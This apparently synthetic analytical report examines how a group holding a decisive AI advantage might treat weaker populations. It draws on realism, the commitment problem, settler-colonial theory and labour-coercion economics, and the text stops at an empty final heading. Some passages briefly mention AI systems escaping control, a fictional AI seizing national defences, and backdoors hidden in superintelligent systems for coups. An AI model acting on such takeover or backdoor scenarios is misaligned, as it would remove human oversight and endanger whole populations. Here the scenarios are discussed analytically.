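# How a group with a decisive AI advantage would treat a weaker population: domination, extraction, neglect or coexistence

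## What a decisive advantage is and what outcomes are possible

A decisive advantage is a lead in technology, wealth and arms so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else despite their resistance. Since the mid-2010s, some philosophers, economists and security analysts have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could give such a lead to one state, one company or one small faction. Most of them ask whether the lead is possible and who would get it first. They pay much less attention to what the holder would then do. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, notes that most advocates of an American race to powerful AI advise only that America get there before its rivals.

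Suppose that one government commands AI systems that do most of the research, factory work and fighting that people used to do, and that no other government can match or stop them. A rice farmer abroad owns a plot of land, earns a little money and votes for a local council. An office clerk in the leading country has a flat, a salary and a vote. How much of this would either of them still have a generation later? The dominant group here is a group of people who use AI, and the weaker population is whoever they outmatch, abroad or at home. Much of the theory is about AI systems that seize power for themselves, and only part of it applies to people who hold power through AI.

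### More than an ordinary lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). As quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) requires that the holder be able to get its way by every lever of power and keep that position indefinitely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, sets a lower initial requirement. The holder only has to be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, because it will then come to dominate in time.

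These writers disagree about whether the definition should include the will to use an advantage. pimpale includes it, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use is no advantage. For example, a germ that kills 99 percent of humanity might be useful to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. Bostrom keeps ability and willingness separate, as does Sytsma (2026) in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The narrower definition, ability alone, is more useful here because this report is about what the holder would choose to do.

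Many very large leads fall short of this standard. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the side that was stronger by every measure failed to install or keep the government it wanted. His other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, where at most a few hundred people with Stone Age tools have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is weaker evidence than the wars because a modern army could take it quickly, but outsiders have little to gain there and do not want to kill the inhabitants. It still shows that what an advantage can achieve depends on what its holder is prepared to do.

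A decisive advantage depends on the size of the gap between rivals' AI systems and whether it closes, not on who reaches a given level first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a week before a rival would not automatically bring supremacy, and that a rival whose systems stay nearly as good is unlikely to lose its standing.

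Sytsma's model gives a test for whether an AI lead will last. It compares a leader and a follower by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware and capital. Without feedback, the gaps in quality and use shrink at yearly rates *a* and *b* as the follower copies and invests. Two feedbacks counter this. Wide use produces experience that improves the technology (strength β), and better technology makes wider use easier (strength ρ). Where hardware sets no limit, the lead disappears if βρ is smaller than *ab* and keeps growing if βρ is larger. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, both gaps shrink at 0.25 a year and the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1, so βρ is 0.005, *ab* is 0.0625, and the follower catches up. In another, the gaps shrink at 0.2 and both feedbacks are 0.9, so βρ is 0.81, *ab* is 0.04, and the leader pulls away even without AI that improves itself. Sytsma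 calls a gap extreme when the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, which takes growth about 26 percentage points faster every year. Nobody has measured the two feedbacks, and Sytsma says they have no empirical precedent, so the inequality shows which quantities to monitor but cannot yet predict an outcome.

### How AI could produce one

Most accounts of how a group could gain a decisive advantage begin with automated AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from its supporters' statements. They argue that once AI systems do most or all of the work of improving AI, the pace of progress no longer depends on human researchers. Progress then compounds, so the side that automates research first turns a small lead into one that nobody can close. Sytsma gives rough figures: recent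 progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and automated research might cut that to one or two months.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see the early stages of this loop in the coding agents that AI companies already rely on. They also report the main doubt, that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything. The loop's speed matters as much as its existence, and pimpale reasons that systems of the present kind would need months or years to become strongly superintelligent, rather than the hours or weeks that theorists imagined in the early 2010s. Several projects could be accelerating at the same time during that period.

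Copyable labour can also contribute to a decisive advantage. The owner of a trained model can run as many copies as their chips and electricity allow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that this makes it practical to try ten thousand solutions to a hard problem, which used to be too expensive. An AI system can be worth using even if each attempt has a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success, so strategic advantage may come to depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power and energy. The advantage extends beyond research, since a machine that works all 168 hours of the week does about four times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week, before any difference in skill.

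Forethought, a research group, applies this idea to whole economies. If output can buy more labour, and labour makes more output, growth speeds up with size. Its simplest model is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. If one economy starts twice as large as another, the formula sends the larger one's output towards infinity by the time the smaller one's has doubled. No real economy behaves like that. Trade also weakens the larger country's advantage, because smaller countries can pool their markets, so a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow all the others together. The United States has about a quarter, and Forethought estimates that a rise like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70 percent. The objection Forethought finds hardest to answer is diffusion, the spread of a technology to others by copying,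 sale, theft or publication. To stop it, a leading country would have to ban many of its own companies' most profitable sales.

The military route to a decisive advantage relies on automated weapons and cyber operations. According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the idea expect massed drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction, defences against the existing ones, and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Some of this could favour the weaker side. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes how AI lets fairly cheap systems find and destroy far more expensive ones, and a poor army can buy cheap drones too. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, because its holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial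 General Intelligence* adds that even a state with "wonder weapons" would still face several limits on turning military strength into political results, which the United States also faced in Afghanistan.

### Three pairings of strong and weak

The most discussed case is a leading state with a decisive advantage over other states. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled away from the rest, and describes American policy as laying the groundwork for dominance. Rendall and colleagues expect that a decisive advantage could turn world politics from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, into a hierarchy. Patell and Guest use "trampling" for cases where the leader uses its position to threaten another country's survival. IAPS takes the near-total disempowerment of China to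 mean that the Communist Party has fallen or that the country is no longer a great power. These descriptions are about governments and states, whose fate can differ from that of their people, who might keep their homes after their state loses its rank or lose what they own because their government hands it over to survive.

A small faction could also gain the advantage over its fellow citizens, through an AI-enabled coup or from a lawfully held office. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, explain why this would be new. Rulers have always depended on generals, officials and security chiefs, who could turn on them, and loyal AI systems could take over those jobs. Ordinary people have kept a stake in their societies because somebody needed them as workers, customers or soldiers, or needed them to cooperate with the law. Automation could weaken each of these needs.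 In this case, though, the two sides share a territory, a language and often families.

In the remaining pairing, companies in a few countries face the populations that depend on them. A company can set terms for a country without an army if the country's hospitals, banks and ministries run on its systems. Stead and Hobbs note that three companies already control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The alternative is for a nation to control its AI independently, but Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe the costs of this as enormous. Countries can also fall behind even if no one puts pressure on them. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares them to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, where a rider a few seconds behind falls further back in metres even though both pedal equally hard. Similarly, a fixed delay in adopting AI produces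 a widening income gap once the leading economies accelerate.

### Four outcomes

What the weaker population keeps is the simplest way to tell the possible outcomes apart.

| Outcome | What the dominant group does | Life | Land | Income | Self-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Removes people from their land and resources by expulsion, confinement or killing | At risk | Gone | Mostly gone with the land | Gone, or left to a remnant |
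| Extraction | Keeps people in place and takes labour, resources, data or money on imposed terms | Kept | People stay, but others take much of the yield | Partly kept | Little |
| Neglect | Leaves people alone because it needs nothing from them | Kept at first, with no guarantee | Kept until somebody wants it | Gone, along with services | No say in what matters |
| Coexistence | Accepts a lasting relation with them | Kept | Kept | Kept | Some |

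Neglect and coexistence are the hardest outcomes to tell apart, because in both the dominant group leaves the weaker population where it is. Under coexistence, that population still has property that others respect and enough self-rule to make decisions that stand, whereas under neglect it has only what nobody has yet bothered to take.

The table mixes two kinds of power that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Power *over* others is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power *to* act, for an ordinary person, means above all the ability to build a good life. Bales asks what AI systems might do to humanity, but both notions come from political philosophy about human beings, so they apply directly to a human group.

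Having power over people doesn't necessarily wrong them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. Power becomes domination when it is illegitimate. On a well-known view developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit, it can be domination even if it is never used. For example, a ruling group that could take anyone's house, and that nobody could stop, dominates the householders even if it never takes a house and they are unharmed. Bales goes further and counts it as domination when a master's commands happen to benefit people but serve the master's own ends.

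A group can also harm its neighbours without ruling them. If it buys or seizes most of the farmland, water and energy for its own projects, its neighbours may be unable to live. Bales calls this loss of the power to build a life "incapacitation". He distinguishes it from "disenfranchisement", the loss of any influence over where civilisation is going. In his example of disenfranchisement, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People live well but have no influence over civilisation's wider course. A prosperous, self-governing country could end up in the same position relative to a far more advanced human power.

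On Pettit's view, a decisive advantage is already a form of domination, and even under coexistence the weaker group lives at the stronger group's discretion unless institutions bind the stronger group. The stronger group uses its power over people every day under extraction and hardly at all under neglect, though neglect can still ruin them.

Bales assumes that the AI systems in question have no concern for human flourishing. This part of his argument does not apply to a human group, because we cannot simply assume the same of people, who have consciences, disagree with one another, and sometimes have relatives in the weaker population.

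### Where the predictions part

These outcomes can occur together. One state could take minerals from a province on imposed terms, neglect the cities next to it and coexist on decent terms with an old ally. The outcomes can also follow one another. A dominant group might extract work from people until machines can do it more cheaply, then neglect them, and later displace them if somebody wants their land. Bales considers a gentler sequence, in which AI systems might subdue people while people are still useful or dangerous, and later leave them alone.

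Predictions about how a dominant group would treat a weaker population depend on four disputed factors: the value of the weaker population's labour, its means of resistance, restraint within the dominant group, and the burdens of coexistence.

A population's leverage is whatever it can withhold or threaten that the other side cares about, and it depends on the value of its labour and its means of resistance. Bales argues that AI systems would have a reason to rule people only within a "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to overpower humans but still want human work or fear human action. Systems too powerful to need or fear people would have little reason to rule them. If the dominant group is human, the same reasoning doesn't settle whether people without leverage would be safer, because the group has no need to control them, or in more danger, because it loses nothing by harming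 them.

Restraint covers everything inside the dominant group that might hold it back, from law and voters to reluctance. Patell and Guest warn that it may not last, because leaders are replaced and those who stay may want different things once they can gain overwhelming power.

If the dominant group coexists with others, it gives up the land, energy and upkeep they need and tolerates whatever risk they pose. But war uses up a lot of resources even for the winner, and Bales observes that nations often get the fruits of one another's labour with fewer losses by trading. He also thinks that much depends on how ambitious the stronger party is. A group with modest aims needs few resources and has little reason to take other people's, while one with unlimited aims has a reason to take them even from people who pose no threat and have nothing to offer.

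## The view that the stronger group will dominate and displace

The most pessimistic forecast is that a group with a decisive advantage will subdue everyone else and then take their land and resources. People who make this forecast argue that fear, rivalry and the desire for land lead ordinary governments to do this, and that a government that held back would risk its own people's safety. They rarely claim that the stronger group is unusually cruel. Their arguments support domination better than displacement, which needs a further motive.

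### The Athenian argument at Melos

In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered its territory. Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* presents the talks that followed as a dialogue. The Athenian envoys said the Melians could fight, or become allies who paid tribute and kept their own country.

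The envoys refused to discuss whether this was just. They said that questions of right arise only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They wanted Melos to submit for the sake of Athens' security. Athens ruled many unwilling subjects, who would take any independent island as a sign that Athens was afraid to attack it, so Melian friendship would hurt Athens more than Melian hatred. Islands mattered most because Athens claimed to be master of the sea. The envoys also denied that they were worse than anyone else, arguing that people rule wherever they can and that the Melians would do the same if they had the power.

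Since the Athenian envoys would only talk about interests, the Melians appealed to Athens's own. They argued that fairness protects everyone, and that Athens would need it too if its empire fell. They also warned that attacking one neutral would turn all the others into enemies. The envoys replied that they accepted the first risk, and that the mainland states felt too secure in their freedom to take precautions against Athens. The Melians refused the terms, trusting in Sparta and the gods, and surrendered after a siege. Thucydides records that the Athenians then killed the grown men they had captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists to the island.

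Athens wanted submission and tribute from Melos, preferably without a fight, and removed the population only after it refused. The Athenian argument supports the forecast that the strong will not tolerate independence and may destroy people who insist on it. But the argument also depends on Athens being weak enough to fear a revolt by its subjects, which is why it cared about its reputation. A group that could defeat all its subjects at once would have less need to make an example of any of them.

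### Offensive realism

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer developed the best-known modern version of the argument, called offensive realism, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions:

- No authority stands above states.
- Every great power has some means of attacking the others.
- No state can be certain what another intends.
- States want above all to survive.
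- They choose their actions rationally.

If these hold, a threatened state has nobody to call for help and cannot rely on its neighbours' good intentions. Its best protection is to be stronger than they are. Since it never knows how much strength is enough, it keeps seeking more until it dominates, even if no state is malicious. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, called the theory a major advance but disagreed with its pessimism.

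Mearsheimer thought that no state was likely to dominate the whole world, largely because armies have trouble crossing oceans against resistance. A decisive advantage in AI could remove that obstacle. In a 2019 chapter, *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, Tinnirello applies Mearsheimer's theory, offensive realism, to AI and global hegemony. Tinnirello contrasts the hope that superintelligence will end war and injustice with a strong likelihood that states will use AI to fight. The chapter also discusses Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. If offensive realism is right, following that principle would require a government to share its best protection with states whose intentions it cannot know.

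Critics doubt that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Pashakhanlou's *Back to the Drawing Board* argues that the theory's premises do not logically lead to the brutish world it describes. For example, a state that only wants to survive may be safer with moderate strength than with a build-up that frightens its neighbours into an alliance against it. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict* adopts Mearsheimer's premise that states maximise their relative power and imagines a hegemon and a challenger both trying to build AI that does what they want, but it concludes that such AI would not make conflict much more likely.

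*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the realist premise about survival to argue for cooperation. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Superintelligence endangers even the state that builds it, so each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Supporters of racing can reply that the danger is smaller if the builder can control its AI. The paper's argument also concerns whether to race, and does not address what a winner would do.

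Offensive realism also leaves largely open how a dominant state would treat people who can no longer threaten it. It mainly explains why states seek dominance. Fear of a rival is a reason to disarm the rival's army, but not to take a rice farmer's land.

### The commitment problem

The commitment problem is a more exact argument that doesn't depend on general mistrust. The political scientist James Fearon described it in 1995 as one reason rational governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Suppose a leading state could defeat a rival today but expects its lead to shrink as the technology spreads. The rival sincerely offers generous terms to avoid a war, but in ten years it will be strong enough to demand better ones, and no court can hold it to the original agreement. The leader foresees this and has to choose between fighting now and bargaining later from a weaker position.

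A hypothetical example shows how the choice can favour war. Two sides dispute resources worth 100, of which 20 will come in before the rival catches up and 80 afterwards. If they fight now, the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning everything, and each side loses 5 by fighting. The leader can therefore expect 90 and the rival nothing. If the leader waits, it can take at most the first 20. By the time the other 80 comes in, the two sides would be evenly matched, and the rival could expect 35 from a war after its losses. It will accept no less than that, which leaves at most 45 for the leader. Waiting therefore gives the leader at most 65, so it attacks. Both sides would prefer a treaty that gave the leader 92 and the rival 8, but they fight because nobody can enforce one.

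More generally, attacking pays when

c < p₁ − s − (1 − s)p₂

where p₁ is the leader's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance after the rival catches up, s the share of the resources that comes in before then, and c the cost of a war to both sides together, as a share of what is at stake. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.35 and c is 0.10.

If the leader's chance of winning stays at 95 percent, the right-hand side of the inequality is −0.01, and the leader would not gain by attacking, however small its losses from fighting. A leader that is sure of keeping its advantage therefore lacks this motive for using force. The commitment problem is most dangerous when a lead is large but temporary, so it applies least to an advantage that is decisive in the strict sense of lasting indefinitely.

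A defender of the pessimistic view can reply that no leader will be sure of keeping its advantage. In the example, a leader that gives even odds to keeping its full advantage or falling to parity has an average p₂ of 0.725. The right-hand side is then 0.17, still above the cost of war, so the leader attacks. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for societies to adapt, which would also give leaders more time to worry about rivals catching up. Nobody knows the real values for AI, and a high enough cost of war would reverse the result.

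The weaker side has a similar reason to act before the leader becomes unbeatable. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, describes a fictional case. In May 2030 an American AI takes control of the country's defences, and within 12 hours its Chinese counterpart judges the threat to be almost certain and attacks. The two systems destroy nearly all advanced technology and set humanity back to the seventeenth century. Machines make the decision in this story, but a human government would face the same incentive if it expected to lose its last chance to resist. It might, however, no longer have the means to act, including usable nuclear weapons.

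Victory doesn't fully solve the stronger group's security problem, because a defeated people cannot credibly promise never to rebuild or rebel. A security argument can therefore lead to displacement, since people whom the victor has killed or expelled can't revolt at home. But the victor could instead confiscate weapons and computer chips and monitor for new ones, and AI could make that monitoring cheap. The security reason for removing a population is strongest for a group that can win a war but can't control the people it defeats, and it weakens as the group's advantage grows.

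### Wolfe's logic of elimination

The historian Patrick Wolfe attributed the removal of inhabitants to settlers' demand for land, a motive that has little to do with fear. In many other colonies the rulers needed the inhabitants alive to work, but settlers wanted the land the inhabitants occupied. Wolfe called the result a "logic of elimination". He described settler invasion as a structure rather than an event because settlers come to stay, and the invasion continues through law and administration long after the fighting stops. Davies (2023) points out in *The World Turned Outside In* that people cannot put pressure on a settler colony by withdrawing labour that it doesn't use.

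Elimination is broader than genocide. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argues that the logic of elimination has sometimes taken the form of genocide but that the two should be kept distinct. Elimination has a negative side, dissolving native societies, and a positive side, building a new society on their land. *A Structure, Not an Event* explains that its target is "the native as native". Mass killing achieves this, but so can expulsion, or assimilation that leaves people alive but no longer a separate people. Wolfe used the term "structural genocide" for the connections between these methods, which avoids having to decide how much killing counts as genocide. Elimination is therefore also broader than displacement, since a family may keep its home and income while its children grow up without its language.

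Wolfe wrote about settlers, so applying his account to AI is an analogy, and only the part about labour is secure. Automation could make a dominant group as indifferent to local labour as the settlers he described, but it wouldn't necessarily give the group the same desire for land. Settlers were families who each needed somewhere to live and farm. A group that relied on data centres and automated factories might want certain mines, rivers and power sites and leave the villages between them alone. Its demand for land could also keep growing until it wanted the villages too, and Wolfe's theory gives no basis for predicting which will happen.

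Historians have several objections even to the original theory. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, argues that Wolfe and like-minded scholars in principle count only places where settlers became the majority and gained independence. The theory therefore leaves out French Algeria and Portuguese Angola, although many settlers there had similar political goals. Its evidence is also narrow. Of the 243 articles Schayegh counted in the field's main journal from 2011 to 2021, 84 percent covered only Israel/Palestine, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Because the theory draws mainly on cases where dispossession was completed, it makes dispossession look inevitable.

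This fault matters less than usual for predicting what a group with a decisive advantage would do. Places where settlers gained overwhelming strength may be a better comparison than Algeria, where they never became a majority and eventually lost a war. But Schayegh describes differences among those places too, with exceptionally intense violence in Australia and the United States in the 1800s and less warfare in Canada and New Zealand. Settlers also disagreed about how to treat Aboriginal people. In the 1830s and 1840s, abolitionists and evangelical Christians called for their protection, while landholders, townspeople and white workers each had different views.

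The claim that settlers didn't need local labour is also too simple. In 1966 Gurindji stockmen, Aboriginal workers on cattle stations in northern Australia, went on strike for equal pay. They won with help from trade unions, and they could not have won if nobody had needed their labour. Davies argues that the model is inadequate even for Australia, the country on which Wolfe based it.

Other critics say that Wolfe and his followers mistake what settlers wanted for what they achieved, and overlook what Indigenous people did to survive and resist. *A Structure, Not an Event* warns that scholars who cite Wolfe without engaging with Indigenous people risk repeating the elimination in their own work. The historians Jeffrey Ostler and Nancy Shoemaker, whom Schayegh quotes, prefer to call settler colonialism a process, which allows for changes of direction. In 1975 New Zealand passed the law that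 created the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates violations of the 1840 treaty with the Maori. In 1992 Australia's High Court recognised that some Aboriginal people still had title to their land.

Wolfe argued that the Australian ruling helped only people who could prove an unbroken presence on their land, and that it tied them more closely to the settlers' legal order. This is a fair criticism, but if massacres and land titles both count as elimination, the theory fits almost any treatment of a weaker population, and that population can learn little about its prospects from the theory's predictions.

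### Dominance as protection

Most advocates of an AI lead don't want to displace anyone. They argue that someone will dominate and that it should be a democracy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amadori and colleagues quote its main claims, including that a lead of a few months could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, if AI research speeds up enough. Aschenbrenner thought at the time that human-level AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that China could compete seriously.

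Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that it would win. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In the same year, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expressed a similar hope for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

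Amadori and colleagues call the wider family of views the dominance doctrine. Its supporters believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive advantage and be able to keep the AI under control. They think this leader could then make its lead permanent by using threats or force to shut down every other AI programme. Other people agree about the power of superintelligence but expect it to escape human control and perhaps destroy humanity.

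The AI leader could shut down another country's AI programmes without ruling its people. If it closes some data centres and inspects chip factories, a rice farmer there still has a plot of land and a vote for the local council. The farmer's country loses its independence in one technology, though that technology may come to determine how rich and secure the country is. Some supporters of the doctrine also want to promote democratic reform abroad, which goes beyond stopping AI programmes to deciding how other people are governed. Taking the farmer's land would go further still, and nothing in Aschenbrenner's bargain requires it.

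Enforcing a ban could, however, bring the leader closer to ruling other countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) observes that training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which makes the projects easy to detect and sabotage, but that this could change. If people could one day train a dangerous model in a small office, the leader could enforce its ban only by monitoring ordinary businesses and homes in every other country.

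The bargain also has a commitment problem. The weaker states would give up the technology that might protect them in return for a promise, and they couldn't then punish the leader for breaking it. A defender of the bargain can answer that a leader with nothing to fear gains little by breaking its word. This holds if the leader acts out of fear, but not if it wants something the weaker states own.

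Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of extinction from AI, examine this strategy under the name "US National Project". The United States would have to stay ahead, avoid a war with rivals who foresee its dominance, turn its better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. They rate the risks of war, loss of control over the AI and lasting bad government as high, and only the risk of misuse as low. These ratings are the judgements of two people who favour an international halt, but the high risk of war follows from the commitment problem, because a rival that expects to lose everything has little reason to wait.

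### From "could" to "would"

The Athenian envoys told the Melians that people rule wherever they can. But Athens had left the free states of the mainland alone, and the envoys said these states gave them little alarm. Perhaps Athens did so because a naval power could not easily conquer them, which would be consistent with the envoys' claim. More recent cases are also mixed. Spain conquered Mexico and Peru when it could, but the United States did not try to conquer the Soviet Union during its few years as the only nuclear power.

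Slenzok's *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* objects that the theory treats each state as a single actor and ignores what happens inside it. The theory's predecessors borrowed this approach from economics, where a theory of markets doesn't need a theory of the firm. Whether a government uses its power depends on who runs it and whom they must persuade, so we can't infer its choice only from its position among other states. But a state that had replaced its officials and soldiers with loyal machines would be closer to the single actor the theory assumes.

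Another argument for this view is that restraint has to survive every change of leaders. If each new set of leaders had a 5 percent chance of deciding to displace the weaker population, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would do so over 20 successions would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A single such decision could do permanent harm, because no later government could bring back the people killed. In practice, the decisions would not be independent, because laws and habits carry over from one government to the next. If restraint becomes more firmly established each time, the total risk can stay small.

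The Melians warned Athens that it might one day need mercy itself. A group with a permanent advantage seems to have little reason to heed that warning, because it never expects to fall, but its individual members might still lose power. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system turns it against the rest of the government, for instance through a backdoor that an engineer has hidden in it. Officials who help to establish that the strong may do as they like with the weak could soon be subject to that rule themselves.

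## The view that the stronger group will extract

Athens first asked Melos for tribute, and destroyed its population only after the Melians refused. People who expect extraction think a dominant group would usually prefer tribute, because a population that is alive and working produces things the group can use. They expect the group to keep the people in place and set the terms, as Britain did in India and the rulers of the Congo Free State did with far more killing.

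Even a selfish group has some reason to leave people part of what they make. Suppose that a province produces 100 a year when its rulers take nothing, and that output falls by one for every percentage point they take, because people have less reason to work. If the rulers take half, output falls to 50 and they get 25. If they take 80 percent, output falls to 20 and they get 16. This reason for restraint weakens if the rulers can force people to work, and it disappears for things that need no local effort, such as ore that the rulers' own machines can dig up.

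A group with powerful AI could extract labour, minerals, energy, data, and payments for access to the AI. How much the weaker side gives up depends largely on how well it could do if it refused.

### Labour and the use of force

For most of history, employers got much of their labour by force or the threat of it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) models an employer who can spend money on "guns", the paper's term for anything that makes turning down a job worse for the worker. Examples include guards who catch runaways, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour employers.

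The employer chooses an amount of force, *g*, and offers a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is the value of the best alternative. A worker who accepts chooses a level of effort, *a*, which equals the probability that the work succeeds.

The worker will accept any offer worth at least *ū* − *g*. One more unit of force therefore lets the employer cut the wage by one unit and make the punishment one unit harsher, which leaves the worker just as much reason to try. Punishing costs the employer nothing, and the wage is due only when the work succeeds, so the average saving is *a*. The employer adds force until the saving equals the cost of the next unit:

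a = ηχ′(g)

Here χ′(g) is the rate at which the cost of force rises as the employer uses more of it, and η raises or lowers the cost of all force, depending on law and technology. An employer who wants the work to succeed 80 percent of the time saves 0.8 for each unit of force, while one who settles for 30 percent saves only 0.3 and so buys less force.

In this model, demand for labour raises coercion because when the product sells for more, the employer wants more effort, and force saves more in wages. Good alternatives for the worker have the opposite effect. They make each success more expensive to reward, so the employer settles for less effort and gains less from force. A more productive employer uses more force and leaves the worker worse off, whereas in an ordinary job market the worker often benefits from the employer's productivity. Coerced workers may earn nearly as much money as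 free ones.

The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are more likely where labour is scarce, because free workers are expensive there. The Caribbean fits his argument, since Europeans brought slaves to islands whose populations had collapsed. Western Europe seems to contradict it. Many historians think serfdom declined there after the Black Death because surviving peasants could find better opportunities elsewhere, particularly in towns. In Eastern Europe, however, populations also fell and forced labour increased.

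Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the difference with two opposing effects of labor scarcity. Scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it also improves workers' alternatives, which discourages coercion. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger. They suggest that in Eastern Europe scarcity probably did more to raise farm prices than to improve peasants' alternatives. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2009) add that scarcity can discourage coercion when employers must pay for force before they know whether they will have workers to use it on.

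AI surveillance would make runaways easier to find, which lowers η and encourages force. But if machines can also do the work, the employer gains less from human effort and has less reason to coerce anyone. Under this model, the risk of coercion is therefore greatest where force has become easier to use and human work is still valuable, for example if machines can guard a mine but can't yet dig in it.

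Data labelling is the clearest current example of AI companies using cheap foreign labour. Workers tag images, sort text and screen out violent material to produce training data for AI models. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), cites a 2023 investigation in Kenya that found some labellers earning between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. A few companies hire from a very large pool of workers and can move the work to another country at fairly low cost.

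Most of this is bargaining power rather than force, because the companies benefit from Kenyans' poor alternatives but did not create them. The chapter also describes practices that come closer to coercion, such as restrictions on organising, late or withheld payments, and contracts that place legal liability in jurisdictions that favour the platforms. These resemble the milder items on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's list of "guns" because they make it harder for a worker to resist bad terms.

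### Minerals, energy and data

Several poor countries produce minerals that the AI industry needs. According to the World Bank, the Democratic Republic of Congo mined 52 percent of the world's tantalum in 2025. This metal is used in capacitors inside advanced chips. Guinea has the largest reserves of bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Processing bauxite also yields gallium, which helps chips run faster.

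These deposits give their owners limited leverage. Guinea sent 81.5 percent of its bauxite to China in 2022, and China produces 99 percent of the world's gallium, partly because the other countries with bauxite lack the means to process it. The processor gets the more valuable product and can withhold it from others. Indonesia banned bauxite exports in 2023 to encourage smelting at home. Such a ban could improve a country's terms with ordinary buyers, but it would do little against a group that could take over the mine. If that group also had machines to work the mine, it would need the local people only to stay out of the way, and it might displace them.

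Energy leaves a country mostly as computation. Governments compete to host data centres, which turn local electricity into services that may go to customers abroad. Uzbekistan has offered tax exemptions and discounted power, and India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for data centre operators and foreign cloud companies. *AI's Political Impact* warns that such deals can leave the public with much of the financial risk while the companies take a large share of the returns. Residents have objected to the rapid building in the Malaysian state of Johor, the fastest-growing data centre hub in Southeast Asia.

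The host government's bargaining position improves once the building is finished, because the owner cannot move it. The government can then raise taxes or renegotiate the price of electricity. Economists call this shift the "obsolescing bargain". Investors know this and may demand better terms at the start or stay away. The government would have much less bargaining power against a company that also ran the software in the country's hospitals, or one whose home state had a decisive advantage.

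Data is even harder to bargain over. When a rice farmer asks a chatbot about a diseased plant, the exchange can help train the next model, and a better model attracts more users. According to the World Bank, most users of four leading chatbots in 2025, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, lived in developing countries. A single user's data adds little to what a company can predict about that user, but it helps predict how similar people will behave. A company therefore loses almost nothing if one farmer refuses to share data, and it can still learn about that farmer from the neighbours' data.

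People can get better terms for their data if they act together. In Malawi, a partnership between a World Bank programme and a national research network signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies, and increased the available high-quality Chichewa-language audio from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. Researchers can use the recordings on noncommercial terms, and a planned commercial subscription would pay the people who made them.

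### Payments for access

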